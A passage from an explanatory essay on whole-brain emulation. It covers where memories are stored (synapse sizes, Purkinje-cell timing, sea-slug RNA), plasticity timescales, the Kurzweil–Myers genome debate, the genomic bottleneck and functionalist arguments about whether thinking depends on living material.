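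They found 17 such pairs in three animals. The volumes in a pair were nearly equal, with a typical standard deviation of 8.3% of the average. When one axon had synapses on two different dendrites, the figure was 39%, so sharing an axon wasn't enough to make the volumes match.

The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as distinct if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time. By that standard, each size is about 17% larger than the one below, and 26 sizes fill the range, since 1.17²⁶ is about 60. A spine head with 26 possible sizes can store log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information.

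This precision is surprising because synapses are unreliable. If a spike releases neurotransmitter with probability p, reducing the random variation to a fraction CV of the average takes

n = (1 − p)/(p · CV²)

spikes. With p = 0.1 and CV = 0.083, that is about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike a second. Bartol and colleagues conclude that whatever sets the size of a synapse must average its activity over several minutes.

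Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, analysed some of the same data with a different method and found 24 synapse sizes, equivalent to between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. Their standard error was more than five sizes, partly because they had only ten pairs. Both results describe how much a synapse could store, but don't show that an animal uses all of that capacity for memory.

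A synapse's size is useful to a modeller only if it predicts the synapse's strength. *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021) recorded from connected pairs of pyramidal neurons in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same synapses with an electron microscope, and found that their strength rose in proportion to their size. This supports Koene's plan to infer strengths from a map over Dalrymple's plan to measure the proteins in every neuron, but only for one type of connection in one area of the cortex.

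A brain can also store information in where its synapses grow. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats a synapse's location, like its strength, as a choice that stores information. If a new synapse could form on any of 1,000 neurons, choosing one would store about 10 bits, roughly twice as much as choosing among Bartol and colleagues' 26 synapse sizes.

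Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues found evidence for this kind of storage in 2015. They taught mice to fear a particular box, then gave them a drug that stopped their cells from making new proteins. The next day the mice showed little fear in the box. But when the researchers used light to activate neurons that had been active during the training, the mice froze. Those neurons had lost the extra synaptic strength that training normally produces, but they were still more connected to one another than to other cells. The memory seems to have remained in the pattern of connections after the extra strength was gone.

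That would also help explain how memories last even though synapses change size. *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* notes that synapses grow and shrink spontaneously, which has led some researchers to look for memory in the network of connections instead of in single synapses.

### Could memories be stored inside the cell?

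Randy Gallistel, a cognitive scientist at Rutgers University, thinks memory is not stored in synapses. Animals remember quantities such as durations and distances, and have to retrieve those numbers to use them. Suppose a synapse strengthens whenever a tone comes before a puff of air, and strengthens more if the gap is short. Three pairings with a short gap might make it as strong as ten with a long gap, so the brain could not work out the length of the gap from the synapse's strength. Gallistel and Adam King argued in a 2009 book that neurons probably write such numbers into molecules, much as a computer writes them into memory.

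His argument is stronger when applied to a single synapse than to many synapses together. Artificial neural networks can store dates and distances in patterns across many connection strengths, so a brain could in principle do the same.

Gallistel's best evidence comes from the cerebellum. If a puff of air always reaches an animal's eye a fixed time after a tone, the animal learns to blink just before the puff. Neurons called Purkinje cells control the timing. They normally fire 40 to 80 times a second, which holds back the blink. After training, they pause at the right moment to allow the blink.

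In the usual explanation, the tone activates many input fibres at different delays, and learning changes the strengths of those active shortly before the puff. The total input to the Purkinje cell at time t is then

Σ w_j x_j(t)

where x_j(t) is the activity of fibre j and w_j is its strength. In 2014, Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues at Lund University stimulated the fibres directly, so that all of them carried the same signal x(t). The total becomes

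x(t) · Σ w_j

Changing the strengths now makes the input larger or smaller but can't affect when it arrives, yet the cells still learned to pause at the right moment.

In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022), Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues analysed recordings from ferrets with disconnected forebrains. The training intervals ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 seconds, and the start and end of the pause in the Purkinje cell's firing shifted in proportion to the interval. One volley of input spikes was enough to trigger the whole pause, and later volleys didn't change it. Blocking the cell's mGlu7 receptors prevented the pause, but blocking signals from nearby inhibitory cells did not. Gallistel and colleagues conclude that the cell itself measures the interval, stores it and reads it out.

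The experiments are good evidence that something inside the Purkinje cell controls the delay. They don't show that the cell stores a number in a molecule, and nobody has identified such a molecule. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* proposes that chemical reactions at each synapse store the interval, while *Internal Clocks, mGluR7 and Microtubules* favours a process inside the cell that works alongside ordinary changes in synaptic strength. *A model for time interval learning in the Purkinje cell* describes the mechanism as still debated.

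A modeller could represent the stored interval with one extra number per cell, or one per synapse if *A biochemical mechanism* is right. This would be easy to simulate. But each Purkinje cell receives about 200,000 of these fibres, and no one could read the numbers from a scan without knowing which molecules to look for.

### Sea slugs and long-lived memories

Other evidence against storage in synapses comes from *Aplysia*, a sea slug. After receiving electric shocks, the slug responds to touch by withdrawing its siphon, a soft tube that expels water, for longer than usual. David Glanzman's laboratory reproduced part of this learning in a dish in 2014 by repeatedly applying serotonin to connected neurons, which made them grow new synaptic contacts. When the researchers reversed the learning, the number of contacts returned to normal, but some new contacts survived and some original ones disappeared.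 In living slugs, a little extra training restored a memory that the researchers seemed to have erased. Trettenbrein's *Commentary “Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure”* (2015) connects these findings to Gallistel and King's case against synaptic memory.

In 2018, Alexis Bédécarrats, Glanzman and colleagues extracted RNA, the molecule that cells use to carry copies of genetic instructions, from the nervous systems of shocked slugs and injected it into unshocked ones. A day later, the recipients withdrew their siphons for about 40 seconds when touched, much longer than slugs given RNA from unshocked animals. A drug that interfered with chemical marks on DNA prevented the effect. In a dish, the RNA made sensory neurons more excitable but didn't affect motor neurons.

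The experiment suggests that RNA can trigger some of the changes that training produces, but the "memory" was only a stronger reflex. RNA could strengthen the reflex as a hormone might, by making sensory neurons more excitable, without containing any record of the shocks. Remembering a route through a maze would require different changes in different cells, and it is unclear how injected RNA could deliver each change to the right cell. So the result is weak evidence that molecules store detailed memories.

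If memories are stored in synapses, they must somehow outlast the proteins that synapses are made of. Most of these proteins survive for only days or weeks, as Francis Crick pointed out in 1984. In 2024, Panayiotis Tsokas, Todd Sacktor, André Fenton and colleagues proposed that a protein called KIBRA anchors PKMζ, an enzyme that helps keep a synapse strong, and that new copies replace old ones at the same synapse as they wear out. When the researchers used drugs to separate the two proteins, mice lost a month-old memory, but synapses that learning hadn't strengthened kept working normally.

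Mice that lack PKMζ can still form lasting memories, apparently by using related enzymes, so memory doesn't depend on this molecule. If Tsokas and colleagues are right, PKMζ maintains the strength of synapses. A neuron-level model already includes those strengths and could preserve them without simulating the proteins that maintain them.

### What neuroscientists believe

A 2016 review claimed a "clear consensus" that memories lie in particular groups of synapses. To check, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues emailed a survey in 2024 to researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and to people listed in the programmes of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They received 33 replies from the first group (a 12% response rate) and 279 from the second (7%). About three quarters of those who replied finished the survey.

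Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. But only 45.6% agreed that a complete snapshot of a brain's structure, including its molecules, would be enough to read out at least one specific memory, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity, the most popular option.

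A majority also thought that reading a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. This may be consistent with the first answer, since someone who thinks memory lies in synaptic strengths might still want to count receptors to estimate them, as Koene suggested.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues then asked about a brain perfectly preserved with chemicals and deep cooling. The median estimate was a 41% chance that it would retain enough information to decode some long-term memories, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median chance that someone could in theory build an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories was 40% if modellers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from the same animal. The memory researchers were less optimistic about decoding memories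 than the conference group (30% against 50%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

With so few replies, the percentages may not represent neuroscientists in general. Emil Kendziorra, a co-author, works for a foundation that supports research on preserving people after death, though the invitation mentioned only a survey about memory. In a separate survey of people who work in that field, *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), 17 of 21 agreed with the statement about connections and strengths, but these respondents have an obvious reason to hope it is true.

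### Learning at different speeds

A model that stores memories must also change as it learns. Brains change through several kinds of plasticity, which act over very different timescales.

| Timescale | What changes in the brain | What a model could include |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | The supply of neurotransmitter and the calcium left by earlier spikes | One or two fading variables per synapse |
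| Minutes to hours | Receptors that already exist move into or out of the synapse | A change in strength that fades |
| Hours to days | New proteins make changes last, and neurons adjust all their synapses together | A second, slower strength for each synapse |
| Days to weeks | Synapses grow and disappear | A rule for changing the connections |

The fastest changes in synaptic strength need no new proteins. Suppose each spike releases half of the neurotransmitter ready at a synapse, and the supply recovers with a time constant of 500 milliseconds. If a second spike comes 100 milliseconds after the first, the supply has recovered to only 59% of its full level, so the second spike's effect is 59% as large as the first's. A model can calculate this with one variable per synapse.

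Longer-lasting changes often depend on timing. In the rule that strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires first, the change is roughly

Δw = A · e^(−Δt/τ)

where Δt is the delay between the two spikes, A is the largest possible change and τ is about 20 milliseconds. A delay of 10 milliseconds produces 61% of the largest change, and a delay of 40 milliseconds produces 14%. Some synapses in the hippocampus follow a much slower rule, in which one strong event in the dendrite can strengthen inputs that were active several seconds before or after it. At many synapses, neuromodulators such as dopamine also affect whether the change happens.

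A neuron can strengthen a synapse within minutes by moving receptors it already has, but the change usually fades within hours. For the change to last, the neuron must build more of the synapse and keep replacing the parts that wear out. This takes new protein, and to make that protein the neuron often has to switch on genes in its nucleus. Uwe Frey and Richard Morris reported in 1997 that recently active synapses carry a temporary chemical tag, which lets them capture these proteins while other synapses on the same neuron stay as they are.

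Experiments with drugs that block protein production fit this account. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, such drugs disrupt a memory if an animal receives them during or soon after training, but don't affect recall if given at least six days later.

A model may not need to simulate the genes. Let w be a synapse's present strength, z its long-term strength, and p a variable that equals 1 while the neuron supplies new protein to the synapse and 0 otherwise:

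τ_w dw/dt = −(w − z)

τ_z dz/dt = p(w − z)

Suppose learning raises w by 50% and both time constants are two hours. If p is 0, only a 2.5% increase remains after six hours. If p stays at 1, both strengths settle at a 25% increase. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how one variable could represent gene activity when a modeller only wants to know whether a memory lasts. Finding the real rule for each type of synapse would be much harder.

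### Thinking without new memories

In most current brain models, including Shiu's and Lappalainen's fly models and the Blue Brain Project's model of rat cortex, the connections and their strengths never change while the model runs, so it forms no lasting memories. Zanichelli and colleagues describe synapse models that include plasticity rules, but say their report gives only a glimpse of the subject.

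People with severe amnesia can still think, even though they form few new lasting memories. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides of the brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation, do crosswords and recall events from his childhood, and two years later his IQ was 112. But he forgot new people and events within minutes of turning his attention elsewhere. Clive Wearing, a British musician who lost his memory to a brain infection in 1985, could remember new events for less than a minute, yet he could still play the piano and recognise his wife.

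A person who can't form new memories of events can still reason, speak and use old knowledge, but can't build on yesterday's work unless someone else keeps track of it. Molaison could solve a problem small enough to hold in his attention, but he couldn't have learned the facts for a new job or carried out a research project over several months. He could write notes, but each time he read them he would have had to work out what they were for.

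Some patients also have trouble with thinking that doesn't obviously involve memory. Demis Hassabis, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues reported in 2007 that most of five patients with damage to the hippocampus struggled to imagine new scenes in detail. Losing plasticity might cause this, but it could also happen because the hippocampus helps to construct scenes. A frozen model would still have a hippocampus, so it might not share this problem.

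In other ways a frozen model would be worse off than an amnesic patient. Molaison learned to trace a star while looking at it in a mirror, and improved over three days without remembering that he had practised. His cerebellum and other undamaged regions could still learn skills, and his synapses still changed from one spike to the next. A completely frozen model would have neither of these abilities. Some theories hold that working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, depends on calcium that builds up at recently active synapses. If they are right, a model without this fast plasticity might lose track of a sentence before reaching the end.

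Animals given drugs that block protein production are a closer comparison for a model that has fast plasticity but lacks slow plasticity. The drugs affect the whole brain instead of one region, and the animals can often learn a task normally during a training session but forget it later. This suggests that a few hours of ordinary behaviour don't require slow plasticity. The evidence is weaker for longer periods, because the drugs wear off and don't stop all protein production.

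### Human-like thought in general

A model with fast plasticity but no lasting memory could probably think as a human does for minutes or hours, if the rest of it were accurate. But it would have to start with knowledge. Molaison could talk because he had learned English long before his operation. A model whose synaptic strengths were frozen at random values would know no language and could never learn one. The model's builders would have to copy the strengths from a brain that had already learned, or let the model learn before freezing them.

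A species-generic emulation also needs the full human capacity to learn, which a frozen model lacks. To learn, a model would need plasticity rules for every timescale that matters, but it wouldn't need to reproduce anyone's existing memories. If Purkinje cells store time intervals internally, for example, the modeller would have to add a rule for learning them but wouldn't have to read the intervals stored in a particular brain.

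### One particular person

Where memories are stored matters much more for copying a particular person, because the copy needs the memories themselves. If synapses hold nearly all of them, a scan that accurately recorded connections and synapse sizes might be enough. If Purkinje cells also store intervals in molecules that the scan missed, the copy might blink or move at the wrong moment until it relearned the timing, but it could still remember its family. The loss would be far more serious if the cortex or hippocampus stored memories of events in the same way, though the experiments on Purkinje cells give no direct evidence that they do.

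The copy might still work despite some errors in the scan. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole dendritic branches off neurons in the visual cortex. This destroyed thousands of synapses but did little to change which orientations the neurons responded to. But a cell's preference for an orientation may be easier to preserve than the memory of a particular event.

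A frozen copy would have the person's memories up to the scan but could not add to them. If the copy could learn, a faulty plasticity rule could damage memories that the scan had captured correctly. Suppose the rule wrongly strengthened some synapses by 1% a day. After 16 days, each would be about 17% stronger, roughly the gap between neighbouring synapse sizes in Bartol and colleagues' estimate, and after 70 days it would be twice as strong. Until researchers know the rules well, a frozen copy might preserve old memories better than one that learns.

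## Does a simulated brain have to be grown?

A human brain grows from a single cell over many years, whereas a programmer can load a finished network into a computer all at once. Some biologists think a simulated mind would have to grow too. The best-known argument on the subject was in 2010, between Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and PZ Myers, a developmental biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris.

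### The exchange between Kurzweil and Myers

Kurzweil told the Singularity Summit that technology was improving fast enough to reverse-engineer the brain. In *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, Ganapati reported for Wired that this might be only a decade away, and set out Kurzweil's reasoning. The genome has about three billion base pairs, or six billion bits, which Kurzweil put at about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, so he thought it would compress to 50 million bytes. About half of that concerns the brain, leaving 25 million bytes, which he equated with a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough. Kurzweil added that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it and gave it knowledge.

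Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, replied that the genome contains a set of molecular tools and the conditions under which cells use them, not the brain's design. The brain emerges as cells interact with one another and their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that he reckoned Kurzweil would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps control how cells multiply by acting on other proteins, and biologists had to discover this by experiment because they couldn't work it out from the sequence. Myers didn't object in principle to replicating a brain on a computer, but he argued that getting from a genome to a brain would require simulating all of development.

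Kurzweil answered that he had forecast two decades, not one, and had never proposed deriving a brain from its genome. He had mentioned the genome to rebut the idea that a simulation would need trillions of lines of code. He argued that the genome limits how much information a brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He also thought the brain was highly repetitive, with one module repeated about ten billion times in the cerebellum and another about a billion times in the cortex.

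Myers (2010) rejected this too in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He argued that a small seed can start a process that gains information as it goes, so the size of the seed doesn't limit the complexity of the result. Counting the transistors in a processor wouldn't show how much information is in the software people run on it, and a perfect emulator of the processor wouldn't include the video game Halo: Reach. He also pointed out that every pyramidal neuron is different, so a brain made of identical modules wouldn't work. He added that Kurzweil still hadn't explained how anyone would do the reverse-engineering, or measured how much neuroscientists already knew.

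### Who was right about the genome?

Information theory supports a limit of the kind Kurzweil had in mind. Let K be the length of the shortest computer program that would print a complete description of a particular brain. Growing the brain is one way to produce it, so, roughly,

K ≤ genome + egg cell and chemistry + experience + chance

where each term on the right is the number of bits needed to describe that contribution. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity* applies the same principle, which it credits to Chaitin, and concludes that the brain must be far less complex than a full list of its connections suggests.

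Myers's software example doesn't break this limit. Programmers supplied the information in the game, so the game corresponds to experience, which Kurzweil had excluded. Interactions between the parts of a system can make it look very complicated, but they don't increase K unless they add randomness or outside input.

However, Kurzweil counted only the genome. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a blog post that sides mostly with Myers, objects that no brain exists before its environment acts on it. The visual cortex, for example, needs visual input to organise itself. So Kurzweil's limit applies to an idealised brain, and adult brains contain much more information.

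The weakest step in Kurzweil's argument is from 25 million bytes to a million lines of code. A genome can be short because the cell carries out the chemistry, but a computer would need software for that. The laws of physics may not take long to write down, but simulating them takes a lot of computation. In 2010, simulating one small protein atom by atom for a millisecond took a supercomputer built for the purpose, and a pregnancy lasts about 23 billion milliseconds. Programmers could use simpler rules for what each protein does, but they would have to learn those rules from experiments, which was the point of Myers's RHEB example. A short description of the brain may exist even if nobody can find it or run it. In his reply, Kurzweil conceded that the route from genome to brain was complex but didn't explain how a short program could follow it.

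Myers spent much of his first post attacking a plan to compute a brain from its genome, but Kurzweil denied having such a plan. Ten years earlier, Kurzweil (2000) had described a different plan, which didn't include simulating development. It was to scan a brain and recreate its local processes in a computer without fully understanding the whole.

Kurzweil was right that cortical circuits resemble one another, and Myers was right that they aren't identical, but neither estimated how much information it would take to describe the differences.

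### Comparing the genome with the wiring

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and so takes 2 bits. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. Picking out one target among 86 billion neurons takes

log₂(86,000,000,000) ≈ 36 bits

so listing the targets of 100 trillion synapses would take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 450 terabytes. That is nearly 600,000 times the size of the genome, and it doesn't include the strengths of the synapses. A similar list for a mouse would take roughly 10 terabytes, according to *Constructive connectomics*.

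The neuroscientist Anthony Zador did this calculation with rounder numbers in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) and concluded that the genome of a large-brained animal must contain rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of connections. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* could in principle hold such a list. A table with one bit for every possible connection among the worm's 302 neurons takes about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. But the wiring differs from worm to worm, so the genome doesn't necessarily contain a list.

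A rule can be much shorter than a description of the network it produces. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Real brains need more elaborate rules, especially for long-distance connections. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that dividing cells pass on patterns of gene activity to their descendants, creating gradients across the brain that growing axons can follow.

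Randomness can make the wiring take even more data to record without making the rule that generates it much longer. Suppose each neuron connects to 1,000 of its 10,000 nearest neighbours, chosen at random. The rule fits in a sentence, but recording which neighbours were chosen takes about 4,700 bits per neuron, or 50 terabytes for the whole brain. A modeller who wants human-like thought in general could make the random choices again, since any typical result should do, but copying a particular person requires the choices that person's brain made, which aren't in the genome. Even identical twins, who have nearly the same genome, have different memories.

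### Hiesinger's argument that there is no shortcut

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, agrees that the genome is a set of instructions for growth, and thinks the growth itself is essential. According to Princeton University Press, his book *The Self-Assembling Brain* concludes that the information in a neural network has to unfold through a process that takes time and energy, and that there are no shortcuts.

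TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) describes how active genes produce molecules that change which genes become active next. Each stage of growth makes the following one possible, and some steps can happen only once. One therefore has to run the whole process to find out what brain a genome produces, because reading the genome doesn't reveal it.

Hiesinger compares this to cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In John Conway's Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. With the right starting pattern, the grid can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so there is no general method for predicting what every starting pattern will eventually do.

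But some patterns have shortcuts. A glider, a group of five live cells, moves one square diagonally every four steps, so we can work out without running the game that after four million steps on an empty grid it will be a million squares away in each direction. We can't tell from the mathematics whether brain development is more like a glider or more like the unpredictable patterns. There is some reason to hope for shortcuts, because human brains develop the same main regions in the same places despite differences in nutrition, genes and chance. Many details of growth evidently don't affect the overall layout, though they might affect finer wiring.

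Hiesinger acknowledged to TechTalks that nobody has yet shown that a network produced by simulated evolution and growth can do something that deep learning can't. He also said that biology is the only known way to get human-type information into a network. That is true so far, but it doesn't rule out another way.

### The genomic bottleneck

Many animals can do complicated things with little or no learning. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice of different species dig burrows of different shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The information needed for these behaviours must be in the genome, but the genome is too small to hold millions of special cases. Zador calls this the "genomic bottleneck" and thinks it may be an advantage, because it may have led evolution to favour general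 wiring rules that work in many situations. A larger genome was possible, since lungfish have genomes more than 40 times the size of ours.

Zador and his colleagues later tested the idea with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They used a small network as a "genome" for a larger one and gave each neuron in the large network a binary label. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produced the whole large network.

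To find a good genome, the researchers briefly trained the large network on a task, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. They used the small network to generate a new large one, trained that, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times. They then measured how well a newly generated large network performed before any training.

| Task | Large network's size compared with its genome | Correct before training | Correct after full training from a random start |
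|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Classifying colour photographs | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Networks with random connection strengths got about 10% right. In the video game BeamRider, a network generated from a genome about 3,500 times smaller started out playing almost as well as a fully trained one.

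The bottleneck's effect on learning depended on the task. In the photograph task, the generated networks started ahead but improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. A genome for recognising digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. But a genome for classifying photographs helped with learning to recognise house numbers as much as copying the full network did, although the genome was 92 times smaller. When the researchers trained a simulated cheetah to run, uncompressed networks often learned to make it tumble or slide on its back, while compressed ones made it run normally and adapted faster to stronger gravity. These results give some support to Zador's idea that a small genome favours general solutions.

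These results also count against a strong version of Hiesinger's claim. The small network calculates each connection directly from two labels, so compact instructions can produce a working network without anything like embryonic development. But the tasks were far simpler than human thought, and the compression factor was hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the roughly 600,000 calculated above. Shuvaev and colleagues also say their method isn't a realistic model of development or evolution. In particular, what each large network learned went straight back into its genome, which doesn't happen in animals.

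### Copying an adult brain

None of this means that an emulation made from a scan of an adult would have to grow. Suppose someone photographs a Game of Life grid after a million steps and sets up a second grid to match. From then on, the second grid will do exactly what the first does, even though it never went through those steps. Running the steps may have been the only way to find out what pattern they would produce, but copying the pattern doesn't require running them again.

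A simulated brain doesn't have to be grown if the copy includes everything that affects what happens next. Sandberg and Bostrom assume this in their definition of emulation, since a brain's next state depends on its present state and its inputs. Its past matters only through the traces left in its present state. If a scan misses some of those traces, such as the time intervals that Purkinje cells may store internally, the copy will behave wrongly. Simulating the person's childhood wouldn't fix this unless the modeller knew everything that had happened in it.

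A simulation built from a brain scan still has to model any growth that would continue after the scan. An adult brain forms and loses synapses, so a copy that learns needs rules for those changes, but it doesn't need the rules by which an embryo's cells divide and move into place. A scan of a newborn would be a harder starting point because the model would need rules for years of development. Errors in those rules could produce an adult who thinks differently from the one the child would have become.

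### Building a mind from its rules

A modeller who has no brain to copy needs another way to determine the connections and their strengths. One option is to simulate growth, which has worked on a small scale. *Developmental Self-Construction and -Configuration of Functional Neocortical Neuronal Networks* describes a simulation that starts with a single precursor cell containing a network of genes. The cell's descendants form circuits in which neurons compete, and the circuits can classify patterns and restore damaged ones. The simulation shows that growth rules can produce useful circuits, but it simplifies the biology too much to establish the rules for a human cortex.

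Researchers can also use simulated evolution to search for growth rules. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* describes systems that evolve instructions for growing a robot's body and the network that controls it, sometimes with learning during development. With this approach, researchers don't have to discover nature's rules, but the evolved rules may produce a mind quite unlike ours.

Training is the other main substitute for development. Zador argues that training an artificial network from random strengths has to accomplish what both evolution and learning do for an animal, since the network starts without inherited circuits. Starting from a typical human wiring diagram could reduce the training needed. Lappalainen and colleagues took a similar approach to fly vision, but some of their networks did the task almost as well as the best ones even though certain neurons preferred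 the wrong direction of motion. Training can replace development if the modeller only cares about performance, but it may not produce the same brain.

Zador goes further, claiming that only a machine structured like a brain could match human capacities. He wrote in 2019 that artificial networks couldn't approach the language or reasoning of a four-year-old. Large language models have since gone well beyond that level without being grown or structured like a brain, so his claim now looks too strong. Hiesinger's position is harder to test, because he rejects task performance as a measure of "human-level" intelligence. In his view, a model could pass every test we set and still lack a human kind of intelligence.

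### A body and an upbringing

A brain receives information only through its senses and acts on the world only through its body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that models should therefore include the body, because its mechanics produce some of an animal's behaviour. A recently dead trout can surge upstream towards a rock because eddies bend its body in the right way. A model that attributed all of this movement to the brain would be wrong about what the brain does.

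The trout is good evidence that a model of movement needs a realistic body, but weaker evidence about thought. People paralysed from the neck down can still reason and hold a conversation. But they still have working senses, and their brains still receive hormones and other signals from the body. A copied adult brain would need some source of input, and signals that no human brain normally receives might disrupt it.

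The simulated body might not have to be very accurate if the copy could learn. Adults who receive a cochlear implant often find speech hard to understand at first and improve over months as their brains adjust to the unfamiliar signals. A copy that couldn't learn would need virtual ears that send signals much closer to those of the original ears.

Childhood experience matters more if the modeller builds a mind from its rules for development than if they copy an adult brain, which already has the results of that experience. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel kept one eye of young kittens closed for about three months. When they opened it, few cells in the visual cortex responded to that eye, and the kittens behaved as if it were blind. Closing an adult cat's eye for as long had no such effect. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* notes that language and movement also need the right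 input to develop. A simulated infant that never saw, moved or heard anyone speak would probably not develop a normal human mind, however accurate its genes were.

An upbringing would also take time. A simulation running 100 times faster than real time would get through 20 years in 73 days. But if a human teacher spoke to it, a three-second sentence would seem to it to last five minutes. To teach it at its own speed, the modeller would have to use recordings, which can't respond to a child, or programs that already behave enough like people to raise a child.

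## Could thinking depend on the living material itself?

A modeller can answer many biological objections to a simulated brain by adding something to the model, such as another chemical, a plasticity rule or a body. Some philosophers and physicists doubt that any addition would be enough, because they think a mind may depend on living cells, on quantities that vary continuously, or on quantum effects that a digital computer can't reproduce. Some of their arguments concern cognition, which includes reasoning, remembering and speaking. Others concern consciousness, meaning that it feels like something to be a particular person or animal. A model might have one without the other, so an argument about one may not apply to the other.

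The usual defence of digital minds is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role, which consists of its causes, its effects and its interactions with other mental states. Injury causes pain, for example, and pain makes an animal protect the injured part. If only the role matters, different materials could fill it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the standard form of this claim, which is that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind. Philosophers used it against the theory that mental states are simply brain states, since an octopus might feel pain with a brain very unlike ours. In 1967, Hilary Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that physically different creatures share some psychological states. This doesn't show that silicon can fill every role that matters in a human brain, and functionalists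 disagree about whether it can.

### Metabolism and the chemistry of neurons

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, accepts a kind of functionalism but argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) that a computer could match a brain's functions only in outline. The chemistry that keeps a cell alive happens on a scale of nanometres, where water molecules strike each large molecule trillions of times a second. The cell's machinery is too weak to resist these collisions, so it works by making some random movements a little more likely than others. Even bacteria use such machinery to sense and respond. *E. coli* compares the chemicals around it now with those of a few seconds ago, and swims straight if conditions are improving. Processing information and staying alive are also mixed together in a human brain.

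Godfrey-Smith thinks robots can genuinely learn, whereas the philosopher John Searle has long argued that computers only simulate thinking. But Godfrey-Smith thinks a robot's learning and a person's share only a coarse description, and that the finer details of how each one works matter too. One such detail is that living tissue changes whenever it is active, while engineers design chips to change as little as possible when they run. A neuron that receives the same stimulus several times responds differently each time, and the brain can build learning on those differences.

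This example is weaker against an emulation than against a typical robot. The chip stays the same, but the numbers stored in it can change with every simulated spike, and Godfrey-Smith accepts that programmers can build in such changes. A simulation can't keep itself alive, but that affects its cognition only if the work of staying alive alters the brain's signals in ways the model leaves out. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, replies that Godfrey-Smith's project fails, largely because of how metabolism divides into modules. If those modules are fairly separate, a modeller is more likely to be able to leave some out.

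Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a function can limit which materials can perform it. Many materials can do one simple job, but the brain's molecules often do several at once. ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy and is also the source of the adenosine that made the zebrafish give up swimming. A substitute for adenosine would have to come from the energy supply, act on the same receptors and leave other receptors alone. Guanosine, a similar molecule, wouldn't work because neurons have separate receptors for it, with effects that only partly overlap with adenosine's. If one candidate in ten could do any given job, and the jobs were independent, only one in a million could do six jobs.

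Cao argues that probably no set of green materials could do everything the brain's materials do. A green duplicate of the brain would then be impossible in practice, even though colour is irrelevant to thought. She also counts a neuron's changes to itself among its outputs, because they affect how it responds later. A replacement that matched the neuron's spikes today could therefore respond differently from it next week.

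These are good reasons to doubt that engineers could replace neurons one at a time inside a living brain, where each device would have to exchange real molecules with its neighbours. They are weaker reasons to doubt that a whole brain could be simulated at once, because a simulation represents adenosine as a number, and nothing in the computer has to bind to it. Cao answers that simulating proteins takes so much computation that a digital brain may be impossible in the time and space available. But that assumes the model has to include individual proteins. If it only has to track concentrations, it needs far less computation, so her argument depends on whether scale separation holds.

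She is also more hopeful about narrow abilities than about whole minds, because they depend on fewer of the brain's properties. But she warns against inferring too much from a correct answer. A chess program can show its move on a screen or speak it aloud, so the output can take several forms, but this doesn't show that different materials could carry out the process a human uses to produce it.

Evolution may have encouraged this mixing of functions. *Is the mind a program?*, an essay on an online forum, argues that keeping layers of a system separate takes energy, and that natural selection reuses whatever processes already exist. Hanson, by contrast, argued that brains must keep their signals separate to be reliable. Both pressures probably acted on the brain, so we need to measure how separate its signals are rather than infer it from either argument.

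### Thagard's argument from energy

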